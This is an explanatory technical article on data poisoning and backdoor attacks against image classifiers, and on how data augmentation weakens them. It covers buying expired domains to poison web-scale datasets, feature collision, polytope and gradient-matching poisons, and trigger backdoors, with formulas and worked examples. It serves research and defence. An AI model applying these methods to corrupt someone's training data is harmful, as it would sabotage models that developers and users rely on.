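# Data poisoning of image classifiers trained with data augmentation

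## Poisoned training images and random image transformations

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. These classifiers usually train with data augmentation, in which software randomly shifts, mirrors or otherwise alters each training picture every time it is used. This tends to improve accuracy on new pictures, but it also means that the classifier seldom trains on a poisoned picture exactly as the attacker made it.

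In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) used a German collection of road signs in 43 classes and noted that developers may gather pictures from both trusted and untrusted sources, including the Internet. An attacker might want a classifier trained on such pictures to read one particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Researchers call both the developer and the classifier the victim, and the photograph of that stop sign is the target image. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign (the base image), changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and puts the result (the poisoned image) online.

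### From upload to training batch

The attacker may wait for a web crawler to collect the picture, as *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) suggests. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more reliable method. Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses, each paired with a label or caption, and everyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the pictures afresh. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, whoever buys it next can change the pictures at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten collections in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the collection. For $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly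 400 million captioned pictures. They knew of no real attack on a collection of this kind, and six of the ten have since adopted integrity checks, so these prices reflect the vulnerability as it stood in 2022 and 2023.

The buyer of a domain cannot edit the list, so the label stays the same. The buyer can still create a mislabelled image by putting a stop sign behind an entry labelled "speed limit", but a person looking through the pictures would catch the swap. To pass that inspection, the attacker needs a clean-label poison, an image whose label is the one a human would give it, such as the doctored speed-limit photograph.

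After the download, the poisoned image sits in a folder with tens of thousands of clean ones, and the attacker has no further role. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) likewise assumes the attacker has a fraction of the training data but no access to the training procedure, the network's architecture or the finished model.

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network $F$, often millions of numbers, which start out random. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the network's answer for an image $x$ disagrees with its label $y$. The program draws a small random batch $B$ of images, transforms each one at random, and computes the gradient of the average loss, that is, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then takes a step of size $\alpha$ the other way:

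$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(F(x_i,\theta),y_i)$$

This is gradient descent. One pass through all the images is an epoch, and training commonly takes dozens or hundreds of epochs. The poisoned image affects the classifier only through its own term in the sum, which has a weight of 1/128 in the average for a batch of 128 images.

Most layers of the trained network turn an image into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The space of these vectors is the feature space. A final layer divides that space into one region per class, and the borders between regions form the decision boundary. For the network to misclassify the stop sign, either a border must move past the sign's vector or the vector must move into another class's region.

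The victim's training method determines which of the two the attacker can bring about. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so the network learns its feature space from data that includes the poison. Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained network. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between fine-tuning that freezes the feature layers and trains only the final layer, and end-to-end fine-tuning, which trains every layer. Frozen features make the attack easier for an attacker who has a copy of the same pre-trained network, because the attacker can use it to compute exactly where each poisoned image will land in feature space.

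### Three goals and how to score them

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by their effect on the model. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen test images but not on others, as in the stop sign example. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to associate a trigger, such as a small square patch, with a class the attacker chose, and then assigns any image containing the trigger to that class. An availability attack degrades the model's performance on all inputs, making it unusable.

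For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of trials in which the target image receives the intended wrong label. Each trial consists of crafting poisons, training a victim and testing a single image, which takes a lot of computation, so papers run few trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues average over 100, drawing the pre-trained network, the target and the base images at random each time. Many other papers run only 20. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 trials and 5 points with 100, so small differences between attacks or defences in the shorter experiments are weak evidence of a real difference.

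Backdoors are cheaper to score, since one trained model can face thousands of triggered images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{x}\big[F(T(x),\theta)=y_{\text{tgt}}\big],$$

where $T$ stamps the trigger on a test image $x$ and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ is the attacker's class. Read literally, the formula includes test images that belonged to that class all along. On a balanced ten-class test set, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score about 10%. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, avoid the problem by counting only triggered images from a different class. For both targeted and backdoor attacks the accuracy on clean images matters as well, because a visible drop would give the attack away.

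Researchers measure availability attacks by the accuracy the classifier loses, because these attacks have no comparable rate. Hapuarachchi and colleagues reduced a sign classifier's accuracy from 99.90% to 10.6% by perturbing its entire training set.

The three goals make up one of the seven dimensions by which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks. The other six are what the attacker alters (labels, images or both), the attacker's knowledge, stealth, scope (from a single image to the whole data set), the kind of harm (to accuracy, robustness or fairness), and whether the poison stays fixed or adapts over time. None of the seven covers what the victim does to the images during training. This omission matters because two attacks classified identically can differ greatly in how well they work once the victim crops the images.

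### Limits on the attacker

Researchers limit how many training images the attacker can change and how much each image can change. Without these limits the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could insert the image of the stop sign itself, labelled as a speed limit.

The perturbation bound limits how much any single pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In the traffic-sign experiments, changes of 4/255 were barely visible and changes of 16/255 were slightly visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that one supposedly clean-label method distorted beyond recognition, because the method penalised large changes but did not forbid them. A patch trigger can completely change the pixels within its small square, so it needs a limit on the number of altered pixels instead.

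The poison budget is the number or share of images that the attacker may alter. Shares are often not comparable across papers, for two reasons. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same percentage can give different success rates on data sets of different sizes. Researchers also calculate the share from different totals. In the 2021 paper, for example, Borgnia and colleagues poison "10%" of one class of CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. That is 500 images, or 1% of the whole set.

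Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, also distinguish between adding poisoned images to a clean set and altering the images already in it. They consider adding images more realistic, since altering them presumes access to the victim's database. But altering does fit the case where the owner of some pictures changes all of them before release so that nobody can usefully train on them (researchers call these unlearnable examples). The distinction matters in practice because someone who can only add pictures to a clean set can never poison 100% of it, and when Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned 95% of the sign images instead of all of them, accuracy stayed above 90%.

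*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, also requires the attacker in its formal model to keep the poisoned data set statistically close enough to the original to pass the survey's data-validation checks.

The remaining limit on attackers is what they know about the victim's system. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system, though NIST allows for queries to the model. That allowance suits poisoning poorly, because a victim who trains from scratch has no model to query when the poison is released. Black-box poisoners instead train a surrogate model, craft poisons against it, and rely on the poisons also working on the victim's model. Many experiments assume a level of knowledge between these two. In *Witches' Brew*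 (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows the architecture and may alter a small share of the images, usually less than 1%, but doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters, batch order or augmentation. An attacker who knows the victim's augmentation or defence and crafts poisons against it is called an adaptive attacker.

### The transformations

Standard augmentation consists of random crops and random horizontal flips. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. A common recipe adds a border of 4 pixels on every side, which gives 40 by 40, and cuts a 32-by-32 window from the result. The window's left edge can sit in any of 9 columns and its top edge in any of 9 rows, and half the time the program mirrors the picture:

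$$9\times 9\times 2=162$$

equally likely versions. Exactly one is the picture as the attacker made it. Over 100 epochs that version comes up 0.6 times on average, and there is a 54% chance that it never comes up at all. The number exaggerates the variety somewhat, since neighbouring crops share nearly all their pixels. (A sensible developer of a traffic-sign classifier would also skip the mirroring, which turns "keep left" into "keep right", and so have 81 versions.)

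Cropping can also remove part or all of a trigger. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner stays whole in 25 of the 81 crops and is lost entirely in 32. A patch of the same size at the centre of the image stays whole in every crop.

Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and keeps the label. Additive noise puts a small random number on every pixel, again with the label unchanged. Mixing augmentation alters labels as well. For this purpose a label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion $\lambda$, a random number between 0 and 1:

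$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a stop sign and a yield sign become one overlaid image, labelled 70% stop and 30% yield. The same method works for $k$ images with weights that sum to 1. Borgnia and colleagues set every weight to $1/k$ in the 2021 paper to keep their analysis tractable.

CutMix pastes instead of blending. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, describe it with a mask $M$ that is 0 inside a random box and 1 outside:

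$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For an image of width $w$ and height $h$, the box measures $w\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $h\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image, and the labels are mixed in proportion to area. At $\lambda=0.75$, a 16-by-16 piece of the second image replaces part of a 32-by-32 first image, and the label is three quarters the first class and one quarter the second. If the box extends past the edge, the label weights count only the part of the box inside the image. Cutout uses only the first term of the formula, $M\odot x_i$, and leaves the label $y_i$ unchanged.

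The same paper also tests MaxUp, which makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on whichever has the highest loss.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker picks changes to images; the victim then picks parameters by training on them; and the attacker cares about the outcome of the second step. Geiping and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $x^t$ be the target image, $y^{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it, and $\Delta_i$ the change to training image $i$ out of $N$:

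$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the perturbations that change no pixel by more than the bound and have $\Delta_i=0$ for every image outside the budget. The right-hand part is ordinary training by an unsuspecting victim. The left-hand part is the attacker's objective, which is to make the trained model misclassify the stop sign.

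The left-hand part changes with the attacker's goal. In Lu and colleagues' availability attack, the attacker maximises the loss on clean validation images. Backdoor attacks also fit this formulation, as Borgnia and colleagues observed in 2020, but the attacker usually sets $\Delta$ by a rule, pasting the patch onto the image, instead of optimising it.

Nobody solves the problem exactly for a deep network, because that would require tracing each pixel's effect through the entire training run. Practical attacks use various approximations.

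Augmentation enters on the victim's side. Write $g$ for a randomly drawn transformation. The victim now minimises an average over all the draws:

$$\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(g(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

For the crops and flips above, $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the mean over 162 versions of each image. For mixup and CutMix, $g$ also samples partner images and replaces $y_i$ with the mixed label. The attacker's objective stays the same because the victim normally classifies the stop sign without random alterations.

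The average restricts the attacker, who must choose, before any of the random draws, one fixed pattern of pixel changes that works across all 162 versions. A fine pattern that pushes the parameters the right way in one alignment may have no consistent effect when shifted three pixels to the left. Augmentation also multiplies the clean images, and those that resemble the target pull the decision boundary back towards its proper place from more directions. Borgnia and colleagues, in 2020, compared a successful poisoning to gerrymandering because it draws a small, oddly shaped pocket of the wrong class around the target. They expected strong augmentation to make such pockets harder to maintain.

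Mixing images weakens the poison more directly. An even two-way mixup halves a perturbation of 8/255 to 4/255 and gives the poisoned image's label only half the weight. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, the randomly drawn partner is clean about 99% of the time. CutMix keeps the perturbation at full strength in the part of the poisoned image that remains and removes it elsewhere.

An attacker who knows or can guess the victim's augmentation recipe can account for it when crafting the poison. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw random transformations and optimize the poison against the same average that the victim will use. Geiping and colleagues do this even though their attacker does not know the victim's settings. At every step, they apply a random shift and crop, and sometimes a flip, to each poisoned image and compute the pixel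 changes through that transformation. Mixing is harder to simulate because it combines the poisoned images with other people's, and an attacker who has seen only a small part of the training set must find substitutes for the rest.

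## How poisoned images move a decision boundary

The simplest case is a victim who freezes the feature layers and trains only the final layer. Training then cannot change the vector $\phi(x)$ that the feature layers compute from an image $x$, so the stop sign's vector stays fixed. The attacker has to tilt or shift one of the final layer's flat boundaries past that vector, using only correctly labeled speed-limit pictures.

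### Poisons on top of the target

Shafahi and colleagues do this with a feature collision. The attacker starts from a base image $x_b$ and looks for a picture that still resembles it but has nearly the same feature vector as the target image $x^t$:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term is the distance to the target in feature space, the second is the pixel distance to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The search alternates between a gradient step that shrinks the first distance and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the base image. It succeeds because $\phi$ is so irregular that small pixel changes can move the feature vector a long way.

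The resulting poison looks like a speed-limit sign to a person, but its feature vector lies among those of the stop signs, and a final layer trained on clean data would classify it as a stop sign. Training on the poison with its speed-limit label moves the boundary until the poison is on the speed-limit side, and the target usually crosses too because it is so close to the poison. The target is not in the training set, so only its clean neighbours help keep it on the stop-sign side.

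Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a dog-versus-fish classifier with frozen features, using one poisoned image per trial. The retrained classifiers misclassified all 1,099 targets, but average accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Retraining rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. They attribute the perfect success rate partly to the final layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), which let it fit every image exactly, including the poison.

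A collision depends on the exact position of the poison's feature vector. Augmentation can disrupt it because each shifted or cropped copy of the poison has a different vector, which may not be close enough to the target's.

### Poisons around the target

Position is already a problem without augmentation if the attacker doesn't have the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same pictures have different feature spaces, so a collision in one may be a near miss in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, loosen the requirement. They place several poisons around the target so that its vector falls inside the convex polytope they form, which is the smallest convex shape containing all of them. For $k$ poisons and one network, the attacker minimises

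$$\frac{\big\|\phi(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi(x^t)\|^2}\qquad\text{with}\quad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1$$

over both the poisons and the weights $c_j$, while keeping each poison within the perturbation bound. To prepare for an unknown victim, the attacker adds up this quantity over many surrogate models, each with its own weights.

The attack relies on the fact that a linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If every poison scores higher for "speed limit" than for any other class, so does every point inside the polytope they form. Conversely, if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "speed limit" and gives the target a different label.

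The polytope attack also tolerates more error. If an attack can still work when the target misses by a distance $\rho$, feature collision requires the target to lie within $\rho$ of a poison, while the polytope attack allows it to lie within $\rho$ of any point in the polytope, a much larger region. Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks by fine-tuning a final layer on 500 images, five of them poisons. Feature collision did not exceed a 50% success rate on any network, while the polytope attack approached or exceeded 50% on most.

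The objective has a flaw, though. It reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so the search has no reason to push the target further in, and it tends to end up near the edge. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix every weight at $1/k$, which makes the attacker minimise the distance between the target and the average of the poisons:

$$\Big\|\phi(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(x_p^{(j)})\Big\|^2$$

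The target is now near the centre, with a margin for error on all sides. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation, so making ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603.

Aghakhani and colleagues also crafted poisons against several photographs of the same object at once. With frozen features, the poisoned classifier misclassified about half of the new photographs of that object. An attacker targeting a real stop sign would need something like this, because every picture a car's camera takes of the sign will be different.

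Both polytope attacks need the poisons to stay on opposite sides of the target. Random crops move each poison's vector separately, so the polytope can shift or shrink until the target is outside it.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the feature space has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. The clean training set has two stop signs at $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ and two speed-limit signs at $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. The classifier computes a score $s=au+cv+b$ and labels an image "speed limit" when the score is positive. We fit $a$, $c$ and $b$ by least squares, with targets of $-1$ for stop signs and $+1$ for speed-limit signs.

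On clean data the best fit is $s=u/3$, which puts the boundary at the vertical line $u=0$. The target, a stop sign at $(-2,2)$, scores $-0.67$, so the classifier labels it correctly.

The attacker adds two poisons with speed-limit labels at $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,3)$, directly below and above the target. The new best fit is

$$s=\frac{3u+4v+3}{11}$$

The target now scores $(-6+8+3)/11=+0.45$, so the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Its score is the average of the poisons' scores, $0.09$ and $0.82$, because the target is the midpoint between them. All four clean signs still receive the right label. The boundary has rotated by 53 degrees, much more than in the dog-and-fish experiment, but here the poisons make up a third of the training set.

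Now suppose the victim uses augmentation and, to keep the arithmetic short, that it moves only the poisons. In the first case, random crops only jitter them, so each poison appears equally often at four places, one unit left or right and one unit up or down from where the attacker put it. The target's score drops from $0.45$ to $0.40$, and the attack still works.

Jitter leaves the average position unchanged, but real crops probably hurt the attacker more. The pixel changes were meant to move a speed-limit sign's vector to where the stop signs are. When a crop breaks the pattern, the vector should move back towards the position of the unaltered base image. Suppose the two base images are at $(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$, and the pattern survives in one view out of four.

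| How the two poisons appear in training | Boundary | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| No poisons | $u=0$ | $-0.67$ |
| Exactly as made | $3u+4v+3=0$ | $+0.45$ |
| Jittered by one unit each way | $26u+31v+31=0$ | $+0.40$ |
| Intact in a quarter of views, otherwise back at the base image | $36u+20v+15=0$ | $-0.14$ |

In the last row, the boundary still tilts by 29 degrees, but that is not far enough, and the model again classifies the target as a stop sign. With these numbers, the attack succeeds only if the pattern survives in at least about 39% of views. That threshold applies only to this example, but comparing the last two rows suggests more generally that a poison can withstand a fair amount of random movement if its vector still lands near the target on average.

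### When the features can move

Feature collision is much less effective when the victim trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues added a single poisoned frog image to the training set of a CIFAR-10 network, with an airplane image as the target. Before retraining, the feature vectors of the two images overlapped. Afterwards, the poison's vector was back among those of the frogs, the target's was still among those of the airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. Retraining had changed the early layers so that they mapped the two images to different features.

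They got around this by using 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. The network could not easily find features that separated the target from all 50, so when training moved the poisons back toward the frogs in feature space, the target airplane moved with them. The final boundary again turned by only fractions of a degree. The attack worked by moving the target across the boundary, rather than by moving the boundary as it does when features are frozen.

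Zhu and colleagues also found that poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's feature space almost never worked when the victim trained all the layers. Poisons that surrounded it at several depths of the network did much better, with success rates above 60% when the attacker's surrogate models included the victim's architecture.

Geiping and colleagues drop the geometry of feature space and work with the training step itself. If the attacker could insert the stop sign labelled "speed limit", its gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer. The attacker cannot insert it, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and $g_p$ for the sum of the gradients of the $P$ poisons:

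$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}),\qquad g_p=\nabla_\theta\sum_{j=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}(F(x_p^{(j)},\theta),y_j)$$

The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, holds its parameters fixed, and adjusts the pixel changes to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_t,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The cosine distance between the two gradients is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, which vary too much over a training run to match.

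The two-dimensional example shows why this works. If the loss is half the squared error and training starts from the clean classifier, $s=u/3$, the clean signs have zero error, so the poisons supply the entire training gradient. The gradient with respect to $(a,c,b)$ is $(10/3,\,-10/3,\,-5/3)$ for the mislabelled target stop sign, $(10/3,\,-5/3,\,-5/3)$ for the poison at $(-2,1)$, and $(10/3,\,-5,\,-5/3)$ for the poison at $(-2,3)$. The average of the two poison gradients is exactly the target's gradient, so a victim who trains on these two poisons takes the same first step as one who trains on two copies of the mislabelled target.

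If the pattern survives in only a quarter of views, the average gradient becomes $(1/3,\,-4/3,\,-2/3)$. Its direction is still close to the target's, with a cosine of 0.87, but its length falls from 5 to about 1.5. A small training step lowers the attacker's loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which falls to 27% of its former value.

Geiping and colleagues prove that every training step reduces the attacker's loss if the victim's steps are small enough and the angle between the full training gradient and the attacker's gradient stays below a fixed bound of less than 90 degrees. This does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. The parameters approach a point where the attacker's gradient vanishes, but the target may not be misclassified there. The attacker also aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, and the alignment may not carry over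 to the thousands of settings that a fresh training run passes through. In the one comparison that the paper plots, the alignment stayed positive throughout the poisoned run but turned negative after the early epochs of the clean run.

The alignment of gradients is also what augmentation can spoil, since each crop changes both the poison's features and its gradient at every layer.

Geiping and colleagues tested all the objectives in the same from-scratch framework, with poisons crafted to survive crops. On an 18-layer network with changes of up to 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, the bullseye objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. This fits the idea that positions in feature space are of little use when the victim learns a new feature space. But Aghakhani and colleagues cite benchmark results that the account above doesn't predict. On TinyImageNet, a larger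 set of small photographs, their bullseye attack succeeded against from-scratch victims 44% of the time, 12 percentage points more than gradient matching.

### Teaching the network a trigger

A backdoor attacker has an easier task in one respect, because the trigger will be present at test time. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, stamped a small pattern onto training images and changed their labels to the attacker's class. In one experiment the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean signs by less than 1%. Gu and colleagues describe the result as two networks in one, where the first classifies the sign and the second detects the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. The attacker cannot add a second network, so training has to produce the detector inside the victim's architecture.

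A simple way to put this in terms of a boundary is to write the score for the attacker's class as

$$s(x)=e(x)+r$$

where $e(x)$ is the evidence from the picture itself and $r$ is what the trigger adds when it is present. In feature space, the trigger shifts every image's vector in roughly the same direction, and the boundary turns to face that direction. Suppose a clear stop sign has $e=-5$. If the attacker stamps it and labels it "speed limit", the network can fit that label only by raising $r$ above 5 (or by memorising the picture). Any other stop sign with evidence no stronger than that will then flip when someone adds the trigger.

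Real networks may not be simply additive. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) notes that researchers widely regard a backdoor as a shortcut but have reached no consensus on how it works inside the model.

The attack needs few poisoned images if the attacker can change their labels. On CIFAR-10, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, needed only about 75 mislabelled images out of 50,000. The attack barely worked when they stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the chosen class. Even with a quarter of a class stamped, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes.

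In the formula, a genuine speed-limit sign already has strongly positive evidence, so the network can fit it with $r=0$. Such a sign also has little effect on $r$ during training, even when it is stamped. With the usual loss and two classes, the push on $r$ is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the image's label. A stamped stop sign with a false label might start at $p=0.01$ and push with strength 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a stamped speed-limit sign at $p=0.99$.

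The clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues therefore makes the base image hard to learn before adding the patch. Using a separate, already trained network, the attacker looks for the bounded pixel change that most increases the loss on the correct label:

$$\hat{x}_p=x_b+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x_b+\delta,\theta),y)$$

The picture still looks like a speed-limit sign to a person, but its features now point to some other class, so $e$ is low or negative and the network has to rely on the patch. With 75 poisoned airplanes and changes of 16/255 or 32/255, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, against almost never for the patch alone. (At 32/255 the distortion was plain to see.)

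Making the image merely uninformative is less effective. Turner and colleagues found that a little random noise helped the attack but a lot hurt it. They argue that an image with no evidence either way needs only a small $r$ to be classified correctly, which is not enough to overcome a clear stop sign at test time. A poisoned image that contains evidence against its label needs a large $r$.

Augmentation can weaken both patch attacks by moving the trigger or cutting part of it off. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so shifting the patch should harm the attack less than cropping it in half. If a crop removes the patch altogether, a mislabelled stop sign becomes an ordinary labelling error, and the network learns nothing about the trigger from it. In the clean-label attack, a crop that keeps the patch may still weaken the pixel changes that made the image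 hard to classify, and the network can then classify it without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues found that flips and crops hindered this attack, but copying the patch into all four corners restored its effectiveness.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training set entirely. They combine a backdoor with a feature collision. The attacker stamps the trigger on a stop sign $x_s$, giving $T(x_s)$, and then searches for a picture that looks like an ordinary speed-limit sign but has the features of the stamped stop sign:

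$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(T(x_s))\|^2\qquad\text{with}\quad\|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A single such poison might work only for that one stop sign with the trigger in that one place. So at every step the attacker draws a new batch of stop signs, stamps each at a random position, pairs each poison with a nearby stamped image in feature space, and moves the poison a little closer to that image. The poisons gradually spread across the region of feature space that stamped stop signs occupy. When the victim retrains the final layer, the boundary shifts towards that region, and some of the stamped stop signs end up on the wrong side. In one case, a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture, pasted at random positions, cut the accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%.

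The hidden-trigger attack keeps its trigger out of the training images, so cropping them cannot cut up the trigger. Cropping can still move the poisons' feature vectors away from those of the stamped stop signs, a weakness the attack shares with feature collision. Saha and colleagues randomised the trigger's position, but that prepares the attack for different placements at test time and does not protect the poisons from the victim's crops.

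### Gerrymandering and smooth boundaries

Borgnia and colleagues compared both backdoor and targeted attacks to gerrymandering, an idea they credited to the gradient-matching paper. Deep networks are flexible enough to learn an erratic decision boundary that surrounds the target with a pocket of the wrong class. Accuracy on other images barely changes because almost no other images fall inside the pocket.

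A pocket requires a score that changes steeply. In the two-dimensional example, the clean classifier's score rises by 1/3 per unit of distance. Suppose a different target lies half a unit from a clean stop sign that scores $-1$. For the target to reach zero while the stop sign stays at $-1$, the score must rise by 2 per unit between them, six times as steeply as in the clean classifier. If training kept the slope at 1/3 everywhere and the stop sign still scored $-1$, the target could score no higher than $-1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=-0.83$, whatever the attacker did.

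Strong augmentation may impose that kind of limit. Mixup's blended labels push the score to change gradually along the line between any two training images. A blend of two stop signs is labelled 100% stop, so training penalises the model if it classifies a small region between them as a speed-limit sign. Borgnia and colleagues describe this as making class regions more convex and removing small non-convex ones. They also argue that MaxUp acts as a penalty on steep gradients because it trains on whichever of several augmented copies has the highest loss.

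The gerrymandering explanation is plausible for targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch. It also fits the results of Shafahi and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded on 70% of airplanes that the network had classified with low confidence and 53% of randomly chosen ones. A target at the fringe of its class has fewer clean images near it, so the boundary doesn't have to bend as much to reach it. But Borgnia and colleagues proposed gerrymandering to motivate their defence and did not map any boundaries to check for pockets.

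It fits the other attacks less well. A backdoor has to capture the large region containing every image with the trigger, and mixup did nothing against a patch on every image of a class. With frozen features, the final layer's boundary is flat, which is as smooth as a boundary can be, yet a single poison worked in all 1,099 trials. By the polytope argument, if a target lies in the convex polytope formed by clean stop signs, no linear classifier can misclassify it without also misclassifying at least one of those signs. But the target at $(-2,2)$ in the example lies outside any such polytope, as do most targets when the feature space has more dimensions than there are training images. A flat boundary can then separate the target from the rest of its class without forming a pocket, so flatness alone gives no protection.

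## What mathematical models predict about augmentation

The two-dimensional example suggested that a poison can survive augmentation if it still lands near the target on average, but an example with six training points is weak evidence about a training set of 50,000. Two published results give formulas for larger training sets. One models the classifier as kernel regression, and the other treats mixup with added noise as a privacy mechanism.

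### Counting near-identical poisons

Kernel regression scores a new image by its similarity to every training image. A function $k(x,x')$, the kernel, measures that similarity. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses the version with a ridge term, in which $n$ training images $x_i$ have numerical labels $y_i$, for instance $-1$ for stop signs and $+1$ for speed-limit signs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

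Here $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of labels. The ridge parameter $\lambda$ keeps the weights $\alpha_i$ small, so that the model doesn't fit every label exactly.

Kernel regression is a reasonable but limited stand-in for a neural network. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a convolutional network trained with squared error turns into kernel regression as its layers become infinitely wide, and that the architecture fixes the kernel in advance. The paper's best kernel classifier reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the level of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

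Granziol places $m$ mislabelled poisons almost on top of each other at a point $\zeta$, all with the label $y_t$, and asks what happens at the trigger point $x_0$, a test image that carries the trigger. Write $k_0=k(x_0,\zeta)$ for the similarity between the trigger point and the poisons, $k_\zeta=k(\zeta,\zeta)$ for the poisons' similarity to each other, and $c=n\lambda$. If the clean images have negligible similarity to the poisons, every poison receives the same weight, $y_t/(c+k_\zeta m)$. Adding up the $m$ weights gives the shift in the score at the trigger point:

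$$\Delta f(x_0)=k_0\,y_t\,\frac{m}{c+k_\zeta m}$$

If, for example, $c=50$ (50,000 images with $\lambda=0.001$) and $k_0$, $k_\zeta$ and $y_t$ are all 1, five poisons shift the score by $5/55=0.09$, 50 poisons by $50/100=0.50$, and 500 by $500/550=0.91$. The first tenfold increase multiplies the effect by 5.5 and the second by only 1.8, because the shift cannot exceed 1.

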